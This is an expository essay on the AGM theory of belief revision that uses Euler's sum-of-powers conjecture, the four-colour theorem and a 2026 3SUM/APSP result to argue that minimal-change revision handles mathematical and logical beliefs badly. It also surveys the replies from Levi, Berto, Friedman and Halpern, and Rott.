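# Revising mathematical and logical beliefs: where minimal change gives trivial answers

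## A corrected mathematical mistake and the standard theory of belief change

Belief revision is the study of how a reasoner should change their beliefs when they receive new information. It became a field in the mid-1980s, bringing together computer scientists' work on updating databases and philosophers' work on rational changes of mind. Its stock examples concern ordinary facts, such as whether Cleopatra had a son or whether a coin landed heads. But people also change their minds about mathematics, and occasionally about logic, without losing their other beliefs. The field's dominant theory, AGM (the initials of its three authors), works well for ordinary facts but badly for mathematics.

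### Euler's conjecture, and Clara

Leonhard Euler proposed a generalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1769, the date given in Malter, Schleicher and Zagier's *New Looks at Old Number Theory*. Fermat had claimed that two nth powers never add up to another nth power when n is greater than 2. Euler claimed, as MathWorld's *Euler's Sum of Powers Conjecture* states it, that it always takes at least n nth powers to add up to another one. Three fourth powers would then never add up to a fourth power, and four fifth powers would never add up to a fifth power.

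He had no proof. Euler, in *Observations on two fourth powers*, a paper he presented to the St Petersburg Academy in January 1772, wrote of the fourth-power case that "one would hardly have any more doubt", and admitted in the same sentence that nobody had demonstrated it. The general conjecture lasted nearly two centuries. Then Lander and Parkin (1966), in *Counterexample to Euler's Conjecture on sums of like powers*, reported in a few lines of text that a direct search on a CDC 6600 computer had turned up this:

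27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Anyone can check the equation. The terms on the left are 14,348,907; 4,182,119,424; 16,105,100,000; and 41,615,795,893, and both sides equal 61,917,364,224. The search was once a job for the most powerful machine in the world, but Hayes (2014), in *Four Fifths = A Fifth*, repeated it on a laptop with a short Python program and had the answer in about 30 seconds.

Clara is an invented amateur who has read about Euler but not about Lander and Parkin. Three sentences matter for her:

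- **E**: no fifth power is a sum of four positive fifth powers.
- **R**: it is raining.
- **C**: 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

She believes E and R. A friend shows her C, and she does the sum. As one would expect, she accepts C, gives up E, and still believes that it is raining. If she had concluded from E that searching for such numbers would waste time, she drops that conclusion too. She never believed that 7 is even or that Paris is in Peru, even while she believed E.

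Professionals do the same thing on a larger scale. Algorithm researchers long relied on assumptions about two problems, 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP). 3SUM asks whether three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. APSP asks for the shortest route between every two points of a network with n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. Researchers came to believe that no algorithm could lower either exponent, and they proved many theorems on that assumption. A typical theorem is that if 3SUM needs about n² steps, then so does finding three points on a common line among n points in the plane.

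In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions by giving algorithms with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995, respectively. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, discovered the method and later verified the main results in the proof assistant Lean. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and extended the method. The conditional theorems are still true, but the reason to believe their conclusions is gone. Where the link to 3SUM or APSP runs only one way, Alman and Vassilevska Williams write, the old arguments "no longer give evidence of hardness", and it is now an open question whether the three-points problem has a faster algorithm.

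The computer scientist Bill Gasarch recorded a change of mind in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with Lance Fortnow. He included a note from about two years earlier that said 3SUM has no algorithm with an exponent below 2, which he called "just my opinion". He then conceded that this was false and suggested a weaker conjecture, with 1.5 in place of 2. When his mathematical belief was refuted, he withdrew it and looked for the nearest claim still worth believing. A theory of belief revision should be able to describe this kind of change.

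### Necessary truth

Philosophers describe possibility using possible worlds, which are ways things could be, specified in every detail. Unlike E and C, R is contingent, because it rains in some possible worlds and stays dry in others. A necessary truth is true in every possible world, and a necessary falsehood is true in none.

On the orthodox view, claims of pure mathematics are never contingent. Whether C is true depends on what the five numbers are and on what multiplication and addition are, and these stay the same even in worlds with different laws of physics. Since C is true, it is true in every world. E is a claim about all positive whole numbers, and a single exception makes it false. The exception exists in every world, so E is true in none. Mathematical claims that nobody has settled yet are also each true in every world or in none.

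There was no possible world in which E was true, however sure anyone was about it. A careful mathematician in 1965 could rightly say that E might be true and might be false, but that "might" was about the evidence.

### Belief sets and three kinds of change

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the AGM theory of belief change in 1985. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier worked on changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors on conditional sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006, revised July 2026) still places AGM and the models that grew out of it at the core of the subject.

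In AGM, sentences of a formal language stand for beliefs. The language has symbols for "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and "if and only if" (↔). A consequence operation, Cn, takes any set of sentences A to the set Cn(A) of everything that follows from A. It has to meet three conditions:

- A ⊆ Cn(A): every premise follows from itself.
- If A ⊆ B, then Cn(A) ⊆ Cn(B): extra premises never cancel a consequence.
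- Cn(Cn(A)) = Cn(A): drawing consequences a second time adds nothing.

Cn must also include at least the classical logic of the symbols above. A modeller who wants Cn to cover mathematics can add arithmetic. Cn(∅), the set of sentences that follow from no premises, then contains C as well as tautologies such as "it is raining or it is not raining".

A belief set is a set K that contains all its own consequences, so that K = Cn(K). Real people's beliefs don't form such a set, because that would require logical omniscience, which means believing every logical truth and every consequence of what one believes. Isaac Levi, one of the founders of the field, replied that K lists what a person is committed to believing, which is much more than they actually believe. Lin points out in *Belief Revision Theory* that a belief set can then describe the commitments of an ordinary, non-idealised agent.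 The reply is fair, but it leaves out the moment when someone discovers a commitment, as Clara does when she works out the sum.

In classical logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction. Given p and ¬p, "p or q" follows from p, and q then follows from "p or q" and ¬p, for any sentence q. The only inconsistent belief set is therefore the absurd belief set, which contains every sentence of the language.

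AGM has three operations on belief sets:

- **Expansion**, K + p, adds p and removes nothing: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). If K already contains ¬p, the result is the absurd belief set.
- **Contraction**, K ÷ p, gives up p without adopting ¬p.
- **Revision**, K ∗ p, adopts p and removes whatever conflicts with it.

Revision reduces to contraction and expansion through the Levi identity, K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p. To revise by p, a reviser first gives up ¬p and then adds p. A reviser who believed ¬p and added p first would end up with the absurd belief set and have no way of telling which sentences to remove.

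### Choosing what to give up

Logic rarely determines which belief to give up. Hayes came across the famous counterexample to Euler's conjecture in a 1970 paper that misprinted 84 as 85. The printed equation fails because three of the four numbers on the left are odd, so their fifth powers add up to an odd total, while 144⁵ is even. Hayes could have concluded that the counterexample was wrong, but he decided that somebody had copied it incorrectly and went looking for the original.

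AGM leaves room for such choices through a construction called partial meet contraction. Suppose a language has only two atomic sentences, R and L, where L is "the library is open", and Clara believes both, so that K = Cn({R, L}). She now has to give up R. The first step is to list the remainders, which are the largest subsets of K that do not imply R. Adding any other member of K to a remainder would make it imply R. The set of all remainders is written K ⊥ R, and here it has two members, Cn({L}) and Cn({R ↔ L}). The sentence R ↔ L is in K because anyone who believes both R and L is also committed to "it is raining if and only if the library is open", but by itself it implies neither R nor L.

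The second step is a choice. A selection function, γ, picks out the remainders most worth keeping, and the contracted belief set consists of what those remainders have in common:

K ÷ p = ⋂ γ(K ⊥ p)

If γ picks Cn({L}) alone, Clara gives up her belief that it is raining and keeps her belief that the library is open. If it picks Cn({R ↔ L}) alone, she keeps only the odd belief that the library is open exactly when it is raining, and on learning that it is dry she would have to conclude that the library is shut. If it picks both, the overlap is Cn({R → L}), and on learning that it is dry she would have no opinion about the library. The formal theory permits all three. Which is sensible depends on how Clara ranks her beliefs, and γ represents that ranking. When p is a logical truth, even the empty set implies it, so no remainders exist and the definition returns K unchanged.

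The theory also includes postulates that any reasonable operation should satisfy. Five of them matter most for mathematical beliefs.

| Postulate | For contraction | For revision |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ÷ p = Cn(K ÷ p) | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) |
| Success | If p ∉ Cn(∅), then p ∉ K ÷ p | p ∈ K ∗ p |
| Vacuity | If p ∉ K, then K ÷ p = K | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p |
| Consistency | (none) | If p is consistent, so is K ∗ p |
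| Extensionality | If p ↔ q ∈ Cn(∅), then K ÷ p = K ÷ q | If p ↔ q ∈ Cn(∅), then K ∗ p = K ∗ q |

Closure requires the outcome of a change to be a belief set, so a logically omniscient agent stays omniscient. Success requires contraction to remove the sentence and revision to adopt it. Contraction is exempt for sentences in Cn(∅), because every belief set contains them. Under Vacuity, contracting by p changes nothing if the agent doesn't believe p, and revising by p simply adds it if p is compatible with the agent's beliefs. Extensionality requires logically equivalent sentences to be treated the same way. Consistency requires the result of a revision to be consistent unless the input is inconsistent.

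Two more postulates complete the list for contraction. Inclusion, K ÷ p ⊆ K, means that contraction adds no new beliefs. Recovery, K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p, means that adding p back restores every belief lost in removing it. An operation on a belief set is a partial meet contraction if and only if it satisfies these two postulates together with Closure, Success, Vacuity and Extensionality. Recovery is the contested postulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reader who believes from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book was a novel, and stops believing that she had any child. A reliable source then tells the reader that she had a child. Under Recovery, the reader must again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, although the source mentioned neither.

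### Grove's spheres

In 1988 Adam Grove recast the theory in terms of possible worlds. His worlds are maximal consistent sets of sentences, which means that each is free of contradiction and contains, for every sentence in the language, either that sentence or its negation. A belief set K corresponds to the set [K] of worlds in which every member of K is true. The more someone believes, the fewer worlds [K] contains. Similarly, [p] is the set of worlds in which p is true.

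Grove drew nested spheres around [K]. They form a plausibility order, which ranks worlds by how readily the agent would fall back on them. To revise by p, the agent moves outwards from [K] to the smallest sphere that contains any p-worlds, and the p-worlds in that sphere become the new [K]. To contract by p, the agent keeps all the worlds in [K] and adds the nearest ones in which p is false. Grove proved that sphere-based revision coincides with partial meet revision, provided that γ chooses remainders by a transitive preference relation.

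Clara's two atomic sentences give four worlds. She believes R and L, so [K] contains only w₁. She thinks the weather and the library are unconnected, and she finds a world that differs from her beliefs on one point more plausible than one that differs on both.

| World | Raining? | Library open? | First appears in |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | yes | yes | innermost sphere |
| w₂ | no | yes | second sphere |
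| w₃ | yes | no | second sphere |
| w₄ | no | no | third sphere |

She looks out of the window and sees that it is dry. The worlds where ¬R is true are w₂ and w₄. The innermost sphere contains neither, but the second contains w₂, so her new [K] is {w₂}. She now believes that it is dry and that the library is open. The revision has corrected her mistake and kept the unrelated belief, as it should. If she had instead been told only that R and L were not both true, the nearest worlds consistent with this would have been w₂ and w₃, and she would have believed that exactly one of R and L was true without having a view on which.

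The spheres can also encode dependence between beliefs. Suppose L is instead "the open-air concert is off", which Clara believes only because of the rain. A dry day with the concert on is then more plausible to her than a dry day with the concert off, so the two dry worlds change places. When she sees that it is dry, she gives up both her belief in the rain and her belief that the concert is off. R does not logically imply that the concert is off, in this language or any other, so only the plausibility order connects the two beliefs.

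The theory has critics even when the beliefs concern ordinary facts. Lin adapts an example from Robert Stalnaker about an agent who believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. When she learns that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, she becomes unsure whether both are Italian or both French, but she still believes that Satie is French. Then she learns that Verdi and Satie are compatriots. This is compatible with everything she now believes, so Vacuity requires her to keep her belief about Satie and conclude that all three composers are French. Lin's agent instead becomes unsure about Satie too, and it is hard to see why that would be irrational. Defenders of AGM may still have an answer. But the two sides disagree only about whether she should keep that one belief, and both can describe her state before and after each change.

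Mathematical claims raise a more basic difficulty. In Grove's model, a claim affects a revision only through the set of worlds in which it is true. The four-world example depends on R and L having different sets. If the worlds respect arithmetic, C is true in all of them, like "2 + 2 = 4", and E is true in none, like "7 is even". Philosophers call a model hyperintensional if it can treat two necessarily equivalent claims differently. Once Cn includes arithmetic, Extensionality prevents AGM from doing this, so the theory fails for Clara's fifth powers, although it easily handles the dry day and the open library.

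## Why the standard theory gives trivial answers about necessary truths

AGM lets the modeller decide how much Cn covers, so mathematics can be represented in three ways. It can be part of Cn, which commits everyone to it automatically. Its axioms can be ordinary beliefs in K, like beliefs about the weather. Or each mathematical claim can be an atomic sentence with no logical connection to the others. All three misrepresent Clara's change of mind, for different reasons.

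### Mathematics as part of the logic

David Makinson, one of AGM's founders, described a general way to build subject matter into a consequence operation. As *Nonmonotonic variants of pivotal assumptions and tableau* explains it, the modeller fixes a set of hidden premises that are available in every inference. Let Cl be classical consequence and let M be the usual axioms of arithmetic. Then define

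Cn(X) = Cl(M ∪ X)

A sentence now follows from X if it follows classically from X together with the axioms. This operation still meets the three conditions on Cn and keeps the other formal properties that the AGM results rely on.

Fifth powers require only multiplication, so the axioms prove C by direct calculation. Since C gives a counterexample to E, the axioms also prove ¬E, and both C and ¬E are in Cn(∅). A theorem here is any member of Cn(∅), and a claim is refutable if its negation is a theorem. Both E and "7 is even" are refutable. Four results follow from the postulates.

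**Learning a theorem changes nothing.** Suppose K is consistent and p is a theorem. Every belief set contains Cn(∅), so p is already in K. Since ¬p is not in K, Vacuity applies:

K ∗ p = K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}) = Cn(K) = K

A student who follows Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes ends the lesson with exactly the beliefs she had when it began.

The same reasoning looks harmless for ordinary beliefs. Someone who already believes that it is raining has nothing to add when a friend tells her so. Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, report that Hans Rott considered this principle "beyond controversy". They disagree, because confirmation can strengthen a belief, which may help it survive a later conflict. But an increase in strength can't represent what the student gained. Some versions of AGM rank beliefs by entrenchment, roughly how reluctant the agent is to give them up.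 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sentence in these versions is never more entrenched than anything it implies. Every sentence implies every theorem, so all theorems already share the top rank, and the infinity of primes was as entrenched for the student before the lesson as "2 + 2 = 4".

**Giving up a theorem changes nothing.** Let p again be a theorem. By Closure, K ÷ p is a belief set, so it still contains p, and (K ÷ p) + p = K ÷ p. Recovery then gives K ⊆ K ÷ p, and Inclusion gives K ÷ p ⊆ K, so K ÷ p = K. Without Recovery, other beliefs might be lost, but Closure alone still keeps p in K ÷ p.

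People are sometimes right to stop believing a theorem. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found a mistake in 1890. They then stopped regarding the claim as established, although it was true, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. If Cn includes the mathematics of maps, AGM cannot represent someone who believed the theorem in 1885 and had no opinion about it in 1895.

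**Accepting a refutable claim produces the absurd belief set.** Suppose ¬q is a theorem. Success requires K ∗ q to contain q, and Closure requires it to contain every theorem, including ¬q. A closed belief set that contains both q and ¬q contains every sentence. The Consistency postulate doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to consistent inputs.

Before Clara had heard of Euler, she had no false beliefs about mathematics. Then she read about E in an old book and believed it. According to the model, she then also believed that it was dry and that Paris was in Peru. In terms of Grove's spheres, her new [K] is the set of nearest worlds where E is true. There are no such worlds, so [K] is empty, and every sentence is true in all the worlds of an empty set.

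**For someone who already holds a refutable claim, any theorem is as good a correction as any other.** This is Clara's position when her friend shows her C. She believes E, and ¬E is a theorem, so her belief set is the absurd one. Call it Abs. C is consistent, so by Consistency Abs ∗ C is consistent too. It contains ¬E, like every belief set, and so E has gone. Up to this point the answer looks right. But C and "2 + 2 = 4" are both theorems, which makes them equivalent according to Cn, and Extensionality gives

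Abs ∗ C = Abs ∗ (2 + 2 = 4)

According to the standard theory, telling Clara that 2 + 2 = 4, or that it is either raining or not raining, would have made her give up Euler's conjecture just as effectively as the five large numbers her friend found.

Abs also gives her no basis for keeping her belief about the rain. To revise Abs by C, she first contracts it by ¬C. Since ¬C is refutable, the remainders are all of Grove's possible worlds, and the selection function γ has to choose among them. Nothing in Abs favours the worlds where it is raining, because Abs contains both "it is raining" and "it is not raining".

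Ben believes that it is dry and that 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13), so his belief set is also Abs. If the same operation ∗ applies to both him and Clara, they will have identical opinions about the weather after correcting their separate mathematical errors. The modeller could get the right answer by giving each of them a different operation and building a preference for rainy worlds into Clara's, but this would store her belief about the rain in the operation rather than in her belief set.

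Michael Freund and Daniel Lehmann once proposed a similar theory, which Friedman and Halpern discuss. In it, whenever an agent learns something incompatible with her beliefs, she revises as if she had started from the absurd belief set. Freund and Lehmann admitted that this was severe. AGM avoids this result for beliefs about the weather but not for beliefs about arithmetic.

Berto (2018), in *Simple Hyperintensional Belief Revision*, objects on more general grounds to the same three features of AGM: Closure, the collapse after an inconsistent input, and Extensionality. People react differently to a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure, although the two descriptions are equivalent. They can also conceive that 75 × 12 = 900 without conceiving that Fermat's Last Theorem is true. Possible worlds cannot distinguish these two claims, because both are true in every world. Using degrees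 of belief doesn't by itself remove the difficulty, since the standard rules of probability give every theorem probability 1.

### Axioms as beliefs, or claims as atoms

Moving mathematics out of Cn changes the results, as the table shows. In the first three rows, the agent starts with a consistent belief set.

| Change | Mathematics in Cn | Axioms as ordinary beliefs | Claims as separate atoms |
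|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a theorem | Nothing changes | Nothing changes | The theorem joins the rest, along with any claim it ought to refute |
| Giving up a theorem | Nothing changes | At least one axiom goes too | The theorem can go alone |
| Accepting a refutable claim | Absurd belief set | At least one axiom goes | The claim joins the rest without conflict |
| Clara learns C | She starts from Abs, and any theorem would do | She starts from Abs, but C is sure to remove E | She believes both C and E |

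For the middle option, let Cn be classical consequence only, and let A be a single sentence that joins the axioms of arithmetic Clara accepts. Seven short axioms, known as Robinson arithmetic, are enough to prove C, so "if A then C" is a logical truth. C itself is not, so Success now requires K ÷ C to leave C out. But every belief set contains "if A then C", so if A stayed, Closure would bring C back. A therefore has to go, and Clara can no longer accept all seven axioms.

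The same holds for anything the axioms prove. If the axioms are strong enough for the mathematics of maps, the standard theory implies that everyone who came to doubt the four-colour theorem in 1890 had to doubt an axiom as well. Heawood had shown that a particular argument failed, and mathematicians withdrew the conclusion because they no longer had an argument for it. Nobody doubted the axioms or had reason to. The belief set can't represent a situation in which the axioms imply the theorem but nobody knows it.

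Accepting a refutable claim causes a similar problem. E is consistent in pure logic, so adopting it no longer gives an absurd result. But E contradicts A, so a reader who believes Euler has to abandon some basic principle of addition or multiplication. In real life, she would just acquire one false belief about fifth powers.

Clara's beliefs are still inconsistent, because she accepts both the axioms and E. The axioms prove C, and C refutes E, so Cn({A, E, R}) is again the absurd belief set, Abs. One improvement is that Extensionality no longer makes C and "2 + 2 = 4" interchangeable, since they are not equivalent in pure logic. With E written suitably, C implies ¬E by logic alone, so revising by C is certain to remove E, as it should. Revising by "2 + 2 = 4" only has to restore consistency, and could do that by dropping an axiom and keeping E. But it is still impossible to tell from Abs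 what Clara believed about the weather.

This model handles some mathematical beliefs well. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Kurt Gödel showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it either. Someone who accepts the axioms, the hypothesis and R therefore has a consistent belief set, provided the axioms are consistent. If she comes to think that the hypothesis is false, she can drop it and keep the axioms and R, just as Clara could change her mind about the weather and keep her belief about the library.

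This works equally well if the axioms of set theory are in Cn. Yet on the orthodox view the continuum hypothesis is no more contingent than E. So when worlds are just maximal consistent sets of sentences, the trivial answers arise because Cn settles a claim, and they don't arise for a necessary claim that Cn leaves open. This distinction is of limited practical help, because the errors that mathematicians correct by proof or calculation concern claims that their axioms do settle. The modeller also may not know whether Cn settles a given claim. In 1965 nobody knew whether a belief in E would behave like a belief in the continuum hypothesis or like a belief that 7 is even.

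The remaining option is to treat E and C as atomic sentences, like R and L in the example of the rain and the library. Each can then be true or false independently of the other. Clara's belief set is Cn({E, R}), which is consistent. It contains neither C nor ¬C, because she has never considered those five numbers. When she learns C, Vacuity applies and she adds it, so her new belief set is Cn({E, R, C}). She still believes R, and she also believes both that no fifth power is a sum of four positive fifth powers and that 144⁵ is such a sum.

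The obvious repair is to add the missing connection, C → ¬E, to her beliefs. Her belief set then contains ¬C, so learning C forces a real revision. If she holds the connection more firmly than E, she ends up believing C, ¬E and R, so AGM gives the right result in this example.

But the modeller had to add that connection by hand. If she adds only the connections Clara has noticed, she needs a theory of which ones those are, and AGM has none. If she adds all the true ones, the original problem returns. "If the axioms hold, then C" is a true connection, and once it is included, Clara's acceptance of the axioms contradicts her belief in E even before her friend says anything. So under the standard theory, either mathematical claims have all their logical connections, and a single error makes the belief set inconsistent or forces Clara to give up an axiom, or they have none, and a counterexample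 has no effect on the conjecture it refutes. A better theory has to allow some connections but not others.

### Beliefs as commitments

A defender of AGM can deny that the trivial answers are faults, and Levi's reply that belief sets record commitments would support this. Levi (1999), in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, gives the example of Jones, who believes that Bill is Joe's father and then learns that Joe is married to Sue. Jones is now committed to believing that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, even if the thought hasn't occurred to him. When he works it out later, he "has not changed any of his doxastic commitments" (commitments to do with belief), but has only come closer to fulfilling them.

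Levi compares belief sets to equilibrium states in thermodynamics. No real person is in perfect equilibrium, and a theory of belief change compares one equilibrium with another without describing the path between them. Olsson (2006), in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, says that Levi's theory therefore does not explain how to get from a state that is not in equilibrium to one that is. Levi left that to a separate study of performance.

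This is a good defence of the first trivial result. The student was committed to the infinity of primes all along, and following Euclid's proof improved her performance. The defence is less convincing when people give up a theorem. On this view, the mathematicians of 1890 were committed to the four-colour theorem both before and after Heawood's discovery. When they stopped believing it, they moved further from fulfilling their commitments, even though they were responding sensibly to what they had learned. Levi could say that performance has its own standards, but those are the standards we want to know about, and the theory of commitments doesn't supply them.

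Clara's case is harder still. For Levi, to have a commitment is to be obliged to take steps towards fulfilling it. If Clara's belief set is Abs, she is committed to believing that Paris is in Peru and that 7 is even, and adopting any such belief would bring her closer to fulfilling her commitments. Olsson remarks that a theory of commitment is empty unless taking on a commitment at least makes a person more likely to carry it out. Clara's supposed commitment to "7 is even" neither affects what she thinks nor guides her on what to think.

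Levi didn't want anyone to stay with an inconsistent belief set. Such a set can't separate what is possible from what the agent has ruled out, which makes it useless for inquiry, and Peter Gärdenfors called this state "epistemic hell". In *Avoiding Epistemic Hell* (2003), Olsson asked on what basis someone there could hope to regain consistency, since any reasoning would have to start from beliefs that support every conclusion. In *Contracting from epistemic hell is routine* (2003), Levi conceded that an agent could not leave such a state by deliberate decision, but argued that the agent could follow a routine they had designed earlier, when their beliefs were consistent.

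A routine of this kind makes sense when a trusted witness contradicts something one believes, because one can decide in advance whether to side with the witness or drop both claims until more evidence comes in. It suits Clara less well. If arithmetic is among her commitments, she has been in epistemic hell ever since she first believed E, perhaps for years, and nothing happened at the time to trigger the routine. Ben may have picked up his mistake about 91 at school and followed it with others, so that he never had a consistent point of view from which to design a routine. A routine would also require information about what the person believed before their beliefs became inconsistent. A belief base, which is a list of explicitly held sentences, could preserve that information, but Abs does not.

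Levi had his own reasons for treating mathematics as fixed. According to *A Critical Exposition of Isaac Levi's Epistemology* (Tamminga 2003), Levi gave every agent an "urcorpus", a core of sentences that the agent will never give up. It contains classical logic, mathematics and set theory, together with the standards for judging proposed changes of belief. Levi is partly right, because nobody can assess a change of mind while doubting every standard of assessment at once. But that argument supports fixing only a modest stock of principles. Clara can judge her friend's equation with school multiplication, without already being unshakeably committed to the falsity of Euler's conjecture.

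Berto objects that the appeal to commitments leaves us without a logical account of what real agents know and believe. This may not matter much for ordinary facts, because commitments and beliefs often change together. When Clara sees that it is dry, for example, both change at once. But in the interesting mathematical cases, beliefs change while commitments stay the same. On Levi's account, when Clara checks the sum, only her performance changes.

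### What it could mean to learn a falsehood

Friedman and Halpern question whether the revision K ∗ p makes sense for every sentence p, as the notation suggests. For the case where p is *false*, the symbol for a contradiction, they ask, "In what sense can *false* be learnt?" On one natural understanding of learning, an agent has reliable senses and knows whatever she observes. Since nobody can know a falsehood, she can never learn *false*, and K ∗ *false* should be undefined. Several theories of repeated revision have the same restriction. The theories of Craig Boutilier and of Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl make no provision for revising by *false*, and a later theory of Lehmann's accepts only consistent inputs.

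Other researchers keep the operation but let the agent refuse some inputs. In credibility-limited revision, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the modeller specifies a set of credible sentences. The agent revises its beliefs as usual when given a sentence from that set and ignores any other input. If refutable claims are never credible, no input can produce the absurd belief set.

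Both approaches avoid the absurd result by making it impossible to accept E. Because they exclude refutable claims, a reader who found E in a book would not accept it, however much she trusted Euler, as if she could recognise a refutable conjecture on sight. The approaches also don't help someone who already believes E.

Friedman and Halpern's question about *false* is a good one for a bare contradiction, since it is hard to imagine what would lead someone to accept that it is both raining and not raining. But people had understandable reasons to accept E: a great mathematician thought it was true, and nobody published an exception for two centuries. The question extends to E only because Extensionality treats every refutable claim as the same input. People can even believe a contradiction if it is well hidden. Gottlob Frege based his account of arithmetic on a principle called Basic Law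 V, and Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from it in 1902, nearly a decade after Frege had published it.

Friedman and Halpern suggest handling unreliable sources by separating what an instrument reads from how things are. The agent observes the reading reliably, even if the reading is wrong. On this approach, Clara would learn from her book that Euler thought his conjecture E was true. That is true and contingent, so the theory can accept it as an input. But to conclude that E is true, Clara needs worlds in which Euler thought so and was right, and there are none if mathematics is in Cn. Euler is then mistaken in every world where he believes E, so Clara would conclude that E is false as soon as she read that he believed it.

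### Five tests

Berto describes two conflicting aims. A theory should have enough logical structure to be worth formalising, and it should apply to agents of some interest. A theory designed only for the first aim describes infallible reasoners, while one designed only for the second can end up with hardly any logic. The proposals for repairing AGM balance these aims differently, and five tests help to compare them.

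1. **Can an agent hold a false mathematical belief without believing everything?** Clara did, and so did Euler. A theory that cannot describe her before the correction has little chance of describing the correction.

2. **Can an agent withdraw a mathematical or logical belief?** This has to include withdrawing a belief that is in fact true, as mathematicians did in 1890, and withdrawing it without adopting its negation. Logic belongs here because people revise that too. L. E. J. Brouwer rejected the general law that every claim is either true or false, and he went on doing mathematics.

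3. **Does the agent keep unrelated beliefs?** Clara should still think that it is raining, and she should think so because she thought so before. A selection function that happens to favour rain doesn't count. She should keep her unrelated mathematical beliefs as well, including the axioms of arithmetic.

4. **Does the agent drop what rested on the lost belief?** Clara had concluded from E that searching for such numbers would waste time, and this conclusion should go. So should a computer scientist's confidence that a problem is hard, if its only basis was the assumption about 3SUM that failed in 2026. A conclusion that has other support should stay.

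5. **Does the agent stay logically competent?** An agent who believes two claims should not miss what obviously follows from them. Without this requirement, the model with separate atoms would look like a success, since it lets Clara hold E, withdraw it whenever she likes and keep the rain. "Obviously" has no sharp boundary, and theories will differ over where to draw one. But Clara's case gives a clear example on each side. Nobody would blame her for failing to think of 27, 84, 110 and 133. Once she has done the sum and accepted C, she has no excuse for still believing E.

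## Revising a list of stated beliefs with limited inference

AGM has a reputation for changing beliefs as little as possible. Whether it does depends on how one measures change. One can measure it by which sentences the agent drops and adds, by how entrenched the dropped sentences were, or by how far the agent has to move among possible worlds. Specialists repeat in print a maxim based on each of the first two measures. Rott, who admits to having repeated both maxims himself, argues in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* that AGM follows neither.

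### What "minimal" measures

In the earlier example, Clara believes that it is raining (R) and that the library is open (L), and then sees that it is dry. Her new belief set could be Cn({¬R, L}), Cn({¬R, ¬L}) or Cn({¬R}). The first keeps L, which makes it look like the smallest change, but it loses "if the library is open, it is raining". Clara used to believe that conditional, and the second set keeps it because ¬L implies it.

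Rott first observes that this always happens when new information p contradicts a consistent belief set K. Let K′ and K″ be two different belief sets that Clara might end up with, and let r be a sentence in K″ but not in K′. Then "¬p or r" is in K, because ¬p is, and it is in K″, because r is. It can't be in K′, because K′ contains p and would then have to contain r. So K′ has lost an old belief that K″ keeps. K″ has also gained a belief that K′ has not, because "p and r" is in K″ but in neither K nor K′. So for any two candidates, neither list of changes includes the other.

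Counting differences doesn't help in Clara's case either. If logically equivalent sentences count as one, her language has 16 sentences, and each of the three candidates differs from K on eight of them. The maxim therefore permits all three. If she keeps only what all three share, she is left with only the consequences of "it is dry". Rott calls such a revision "amnesic".

The second maxim is to give up the least entrenched beliefs. Suppose Clara is less sure that the library is open than that it is raining. Her nearest alternative is then the world where it is raining and the library is shut, followed by the dry world where the library is open, and then the dry world where it is shut. A belief is more entrenched when the nearest world in which it fails is farther away, so L is less entrenched than "if the library is open, it is raining". Together these two beliefs imply R, so when she sees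 that it is dry, she has to give up one of them. She moves to the nearest dry world, where the library is open, and so keeps the less entrenched belief and drops the more entrenched one.

Nothing is wrong with Clara's new beliefs. According to Rott's second observation, AGM produces a pair like this in every non-amnesic revision where the new information contradicts a belief that is more than minimally entrenched. Rott blames the maxim for this rather than the procedure.

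The remaining option is to use distance between worlds. Grove's reviser moves to the nearest worlds where the new information is true, but the AGM postulates hardly constrain what counts as near. Clara could place all the worlds she has ruled out at the same distance. She would then satisfy every postulate, yet give up everything else she believed whenever she learned something that contradicted her beliefs. So AGM allows her to keep unrelated beliefs, such as those about the weather, but doesn't require her to.

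### Recovery

Contraction only removes beliefs, so if one contracted set includes another, the larger one is plainly closer to the original. A defender of minimal change can appeal to this, but Rott replies that the advantage disappears when the contraction is a step towards a revision. If Clara gives up R, she might be left with Cn({L}) or with the smaller set Cn({R → L}). When she then adds ¬R, the first option preserves her old belief L but also gives her the new belief that it is dry and the library is open, so there is no reason to call it the smaller change overall.

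The defender can also cite Recovery, the postulate that adding p back after a contraction restores all the original beliefs. In an equivalent form that is easier to apply, Recovery requires K ÷ p to contain "if p then q" for every q that the agent believed. The possible-worlds picture shows why AGM contraction has this property. *On the Link between Partial Meet, Kernel, and Infra Contraction* (2014) uses a lemma of Katsuno and Mendelzon, by which a partial meet contraction by p adds only worlds where p is false to those the agent already considered possible. Adding p back removes all of these new worlds, so the agent returns to her original beliefs.

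This protection has no effect in a revision, because Clara then adds ¬p, which already implies "if p then q" for every q. Recovery makes a difference only when someone gives up a belief without adopting its negation.

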